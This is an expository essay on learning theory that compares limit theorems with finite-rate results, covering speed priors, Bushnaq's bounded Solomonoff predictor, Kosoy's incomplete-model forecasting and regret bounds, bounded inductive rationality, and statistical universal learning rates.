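A limit theorem that implies nothing about finite runs may still be a step towards a theorem that does. Kosoy defended logical induction on these grounds in the 2017 discussion, arguing that stronger results would have to build on the convergence proof. As a precedent she named a classic paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the merging of opinions, which had more than 500 citations although it has no convergence rates either. Hutter had expressed a similar hope for AIXI in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Solomonoff's predictions are incomputable, but his theory started a field of research on computable approximations, and Hutter expected AIXI to do the same if it turned out to have comparable properties.

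Alex proposed that a limit result is encouraging only if results of its kind usually come with good finite ones in the cases people care about. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps on an input of length n is useless as it stands, since it needs 10²⁴ steps for n = 100, but it is a good sign because a practical algorithm may follow. An exponential-time algorithm is not a good sign if the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Alex thought logical induction was roughly like this second case, except that the obstacle is to computing a rate at all.

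### Merging of opinions

Blackwell and Dubins considered two people who predict the same endless sequence from different priors. If the second gives positive probability to every event that the first does, then with probability 1 according to the first, their predictions come to agree, even about the whole infinite future. If the first person is right about the source, the second loses only finitely many extra bits under log loss, but the theorem sets no limit on how many.

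If the second person's prior is a weighted mixture that includes the true source with weight w, the extra loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits at every point in the run, by the same argument as for Solomonoff's M. Merging of opinions is therefore a good precedent in one respect, since a finite bound holds in the most familiar case. But the bound comes from the extra assumption about weights, and its proof doesn't use the limit theorem.

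### Charging programs for their running time

Any computable predictor has to miss some computable patterns. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that gives little weight to patterns that take long to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general error bounds for this prior and for a variant of their own. The variant gives a string x the weight

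S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))/t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that it has 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Suppose a 1000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. It contributes 2^(−1000)/n² to S, so by the halving argument used for M, the true bit gets a probability below one half in at most 1000 + 2·log₂ n rounds. That is about 1040 rounds in the first million and 1080 in the first trillion, whereas the bound for M is 1000 however long the sequence runs. If the program needed 2ⁿ steps, the bound for S would be 1000 + n, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound is useful only for sequences that a program can generate quickly.

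For random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the variant makes at most a constant times √(n·log n) more errors in n rounds than a predictor that knows the source, where the constant depends on the source. Filan and colleagues could not prove the same bound for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect that it is false.

Both priors have a computable rule for when to stop calculating, which M lacks. The calculation runs in phases, and phase i gives every program of length ℓ ≤ i 2^(i−ℓ) steps. After k phases, later phases can add at most 2^(−k) to Schmidhuber's prior. If the prior of a string is 2^(−20), 24 phases, or about 770 million steps, are enough to find it to within 10%. For the variant, the part still missing after k phases is only known to be at most 2/(k + 1), so guaranteeing the same precision would take about 21 million phases and more than 2^20,000,000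 steps.

In general, this method takes time exponential in the string's length for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for the variant. Filan and colleagues prove that no program can approximate either prior well in polynomial time. The proof is Putnam's argument with "computable" replaced by "computable in polynomial time". A predictor using such an approximation would be wrong in every round of the sequence constructed against it, but the error bounds allow only about log n errors in n rounds.

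The obstacle is less severe when a program can generate the sequence in polynomial time, because computing Schmidhuber's prior along that sequence then also takes only polynomial time. Filan and colleagues also describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that always runs in polynomial time. Its user must choose a time limit in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover patterns that take longer to compute.

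### A bounded Solomonoff predictor and neural networks

The forum post *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) also fixes the limits on steps and memory in advance. The learner receives inputs, such as pictures, and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. It considers every program of T bits and stops any that exceeds either limit. All these programs have equal weight, but a predictor that needs only C bits appears in a share of at least 2^(−C) of them, because the remaining bits can be anything.

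The result guarantees that, in every finite run, the learner's total log loss is at most C bits more than that of any C-bit program on the list. If a 1000-bit program loses an average of 0.1 bits per label over a million labels, the learner loses an average of at most 0.101. Running every program takes on the order of 2^T times the time limit in steps, as for Hutter's AIXItl, so a list that includes all 1000-bit programs requires far too much computation to be practical.

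Bushnaq is mainly interested in data whose source changes. Statistical guarantees usually assume that all examples come independently from one source, so they don't cover a classifier that learns from outdoor pictures of animals and then has to label indoor ones. Bushnaq's bound requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, but it can't be used to predict when the learner will start making errors. If a 600-bit program labels only outdoor pictures correctly and a 1000-bit program labels both kinds correctly, the learner could lose 600 bits early, predict almost perfectly until the millionth picture, and lose another 400 bits when the indoor pictures begin.

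For neural networks, parameter settings take the place of programs. The learner begins with equal weight on every setting in a large box and updates by Bayes' rule. Let w be a setting that predicts well, and let V be the fraction of the box whose settings agree with w to within ε bits on every possible input. After N labels, the learner's total loss exceeds that of w by at most

log₂(1/V) + N·ε.

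Suppose a network has 1000 parameters and each may vary over 1% of its range without changing any prediction by more than 0.001 bits. Then V is 0.01^1000, and log₂(1/V) is about 6644. Over a million labels the excess is at most 7644 bits, or less than 0.008 bits per label. With a billion parameters, the same calculation gives a bound of more than six billion bits. That bound would be uninformative until there were billions of labels, because a learner that always predicts 50% loses only one bit per label.

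The true limit for a large network may be much lower, because very different settings can produce nearly the same predictions, which makes V larger. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate V in practice. The bound applies to a learner that averages over all settings, while ordinary training searches for a single good one. Bushnaq conjectures that the bounded program learner can predict about as well as any network it has time to simulate. The reverse probably fails for some kinds of network. Bushnaq couldn't prove it even for transformers (the networks behind current language models) that write out intermediate steps.

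### Kosoy's forecasts and regret bounds

The theorem Kosoy defended in 2017 was partly her own. A Bayesian forecaster needs the true source of the data among its hypotheses, so the world it predicts has to be simpler than the forecaster. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, weakens this requirement by using models that describe some features of the data and leave the rest open. For example, an incomplete model may specify that every second bit copies the one before it and leave the other bits unconstrained. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members.

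Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that is true of the source. The forecaster sets the odds in a betting market like that of a logical inductor. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not consider computing time. The convergence is also weaker than in merging of opinions, because it gives little weight to the distant future.

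In the discussion, she guessed at a stronger result, a bound on the total distance, over all rounds, between the forecasts and what a true incomplete model allows. For the copying bits, her inequality for gamblers already implies such a bound. Suppose the 20th gambler bets on copying whenever the forecaster gives it a probability of 0.9 or less, and reduces its bets smoothly to zero above that. It never loses and gains at least ten cents on each full bet, so the inequality implies that the forecaster can give copying a probability of 0.9 or less in at most about 42 million rounds. No bet has to wait for a proof, because the next bit settles it.

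Finite bounds for more general cases came later. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved some for repeated choices between options with partly unpredictable results. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the approach to a wide range of decision problems. In each round the agent picks an action, and an incomplete model limits the probabilities of the possible outcomes. An adversary can choose any probabilities within those limits and may take the agent's past behaviour into account. The agent estimates the true model with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market. Appel and Kosoy measure the algorithm's performance by the total distance between its estimates and the true model, and they bound this distance in terms of the number of candidate models. This result is close to what Kosoy had guessed in 2017.

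One of their examples is an agent that plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. Its regret is at most of the order of

H·√(S³·A·T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore halves the limit on average regret, whereas under the best earlier bound it takes eight times as many episodes. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound is the lower of the two from about 6400 episodes on, if the constants are similar.

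Appel and Kosoy measure regret only against the best reward that the model guarantees in the worst case. Suppose one action succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and another with a probability between 0.5 and 1. The guaranteed value is 0.6, so an agent that gets 0.6 and never tries the second action has no regret, even if that action always succeeds. Regret against the best actions in hindsight is a more demanding measure, but for some problems of this type it grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The agent also starts afresh after every episode, so it can't fall into a permanent trap. Its algorithm isn't efficient, and it's an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a similar bound.

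Learning an incomplete model can require many mistakes even when the learner takes no actions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis lists the labels that are possible in a given situation, and the forecaster also predicts a set of labels. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable bound on the number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, of order √N, or of order N, up to logarithmic factors.

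With a thousand ordinary hypotheses, each giving one definite label per situation, a forecaster makes at most 9 mistakes, because every mistake can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. But with a thousand situations and a thousand hypotheses, where the kth hypothesis is that the label in situation k is always 1 and that anything can happen elsewhere, the forecaster may make as many as 999 mistakes. If it predicts "0 or 1" and a 1 appears, it doesn't find out whether a 0 was possible, so it can make a mistake without learning anything from it.

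### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, adapt the ideas of logical induction to decisions. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It draws on a set of competing hypotheses, each of which provides a recommended option and a promised reward.

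The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without bound. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that both guarantees hold only in the limit, and argue that no theory could show how to make the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

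The improvement over logical induction is in computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm searches for prices by brute force. If each hypothesis takes time of the order of g(t) in round t, this agent takes g(t)·q(t), where q grows without bound but as slowly as one likes. The extra factor q(t) is unavoidable, again by an argument like Putnam's: except in trivial cases, an agent as fast as its hypotheses would fail to test one that promises the maximum reward and always recommends an option other than the one the agent chooses.

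The agent chooses by auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The proof gives a bound after any finite number of rounds, since the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowances paid so far. With the example allowances, the bound is about 24 over the first million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

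The bound doesn't show how soon the agent finds good advice. Suppose the first hypothesis always promises and delivers a reward of 0.5, the tenth would deliver 1, and the rest promise nothing. The tenth can't win an auction until its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 · 10^21 rounds. At a billion rounds per second, the agent would receive only half the available reward for more than 90,000 years.

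An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the conditions of the proof. The tenth hypothesis then wins after about 660 rounds, which take less than a microsecond, but the upper bound on the total overestimate in the first million rounds rises from 24 to about 3300, or 0.0033 per round. Both agents meet the criterion, so it can't be used to identify the better one.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that deterministic agents can't always achieve a bound on regret, though this might seem a more natural goal. They describe an offer in which one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the one it rejected would have paid at least 0.5 more. Tor Lattimore made a similar point about prediction in the mailing-list discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, replying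 to Ebtekar (2022). If a deterministic predictor has to name the next bit, some sequence makes it wrong in all T rounds, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" is wrong in at most half of them.

Random choices that the environment can't foresee make low regret possible again. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require random choices, partly because an agent that minimizes regret may have to accept a lower reward than it could get. In prediction, low regret is also possible if the predictor states probabilities and is scored by log loss, as in the bounds for M.

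None of this work gives a rate for a logical inductor's prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, listed the lack of "effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need" among the gaps in the theory.

### Rates in statistics

Statisticians have studied the relation between limits and rates in more detail. Suppose a learner sees n labelled examples, drawn independently from one source, and must label new ones. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that some methods are universally consistent, meaning that as n grows, their expected error approaches the lowest possible error, whatever the source. One such method gives each new example the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the data, and slowly increases the number of neighbours as n grows.

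*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) credits Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi with proving that no general rate exists. For every learner and every function R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a source for which the learner's expected error is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. This holds even if the labels contain no noise.

Suppose the examples are whole numbers, each with a fixed but arbitrary label of 0 or 1, and the probability of drawing a number above k is 1/log₂(k + 2). A million examples contain at most a million different numbers, so at least 5% of the probability lies on numbers the learner has never seen. It can only guess their labels, and averaged over all possible labellings, half of its guesses are wrong. Its average error is therefore at least 2.5% after a million examples and 1.25% after a trillion. Putting more probability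 on large numbers slows learning further, and there is no limit to how slow it can get.

Rates become possible if the true labelling belongs to a restricted class. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, every class has one of three optimal rates: the error after n examples falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. For example, each hypothesis in a class might label numbers at or above some threshold "yes" and smaller ones "no". The optimal rate is then exponential if the thresholds and examples are whole numbers, and 1/n if they can be any real numbers.

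The difference depends on a game in which an opponent names one number after another and the learner predicts each label. The opponent may choose any label that still fits some threshold. With whole numbers, the first "yes" leaves only finitely many possible thresholds, so the opponent can't keep both labels possible forever after that. With real numbers, the opponent can do so by always naming a number between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes". An exponential rate is possible exactly when the opponent has no strategy that keeps both labels possible forever, whichever labels come up. A more complicated game, in which the opponent names ever larger groups of points, separates the 1/n classes from the arbitrarily slow ones.

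Even an exponential rate may be useless for a particular run. Bousquet and colleagues call a class learnable at an exponential rate if some learner's expected error is at most C·e^(−cn) for every source that fits the class, where C and c may depend on the source. Sequence B from the opening section converges exponentially in this sense, because setting C = e^(cN) keeps the bound at 1 or above until the switch at N. Their classification of learning rates is therefore also a set of limit results, about the shape of the learning curve.

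In the whole-number example, suppose a learner mislabels one particular number until that number appears in the data. If the number has a probability of 1%, the expected error after 1000 examples is about 4 in ten million. If it has a probability of 0.1%, the expected error is about 4 in ten thousand. The expected error falls exponentially for each fixed probability, but someone who doesn't know the probability can rely only on the worst case, which is about 0.37/n after n examples.

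Bounds with constants that don't depend on the source come from an older theory, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis had set out by 1974. That was three years before Stone's theorem, so the limit theorem wasn't the first step towards finite bounds in this field. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the newer classification to sources that no hypothesis in the class fits perfectly.

The statistical results also weaken Alex's comparison with exponential algorithms, because people found good rates for particular cases despite the lack of a general rate. Bousquet and colleagues cite proofs that some popular learning methods converge exponentially fast if few examples lie close to the boundary between labels. An impossibility theorem for all sources, or for all mathematical sentences, doesn't rule out such results. But the limit theorem doesn't identify the favourable cases, so someone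 still has to find them.

### What each rate cost

Filan and colleagues obtained predictors that a program can approximate to a known precision, though only slowly, by giving up M's coverage of all computable sequences and its fixed limit on total errors. Bushnaq kept a fixed limit on the extra loss, but that loss is measured only against programs or parameter settings on a list chosen in advance, and running the learner exactly would take an enormous amount of computation. Appel and Kosoy replaced the best attainable reward with the reward a model guarantees. For agents that must learn which of N environments they are in, the finite bounds require N to be small and still allow permanent traps. Oesterheld and colleagues bounded only the agent's overestimates. In statistics, a rate requires a restricted class of labellings.

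Kosoy's prediction was largely right for forecasting, where she and Appel obtained cumulative bounds using a market much like the one behind her limit theorem. In logical induction, however, a bet on a sentence may stay open until a proof is found, and no program can calculate in general how long that will take. A useful rate for a logical inductor would therefore probably have to start with a family of sentences whose proofs can be found within a known time.
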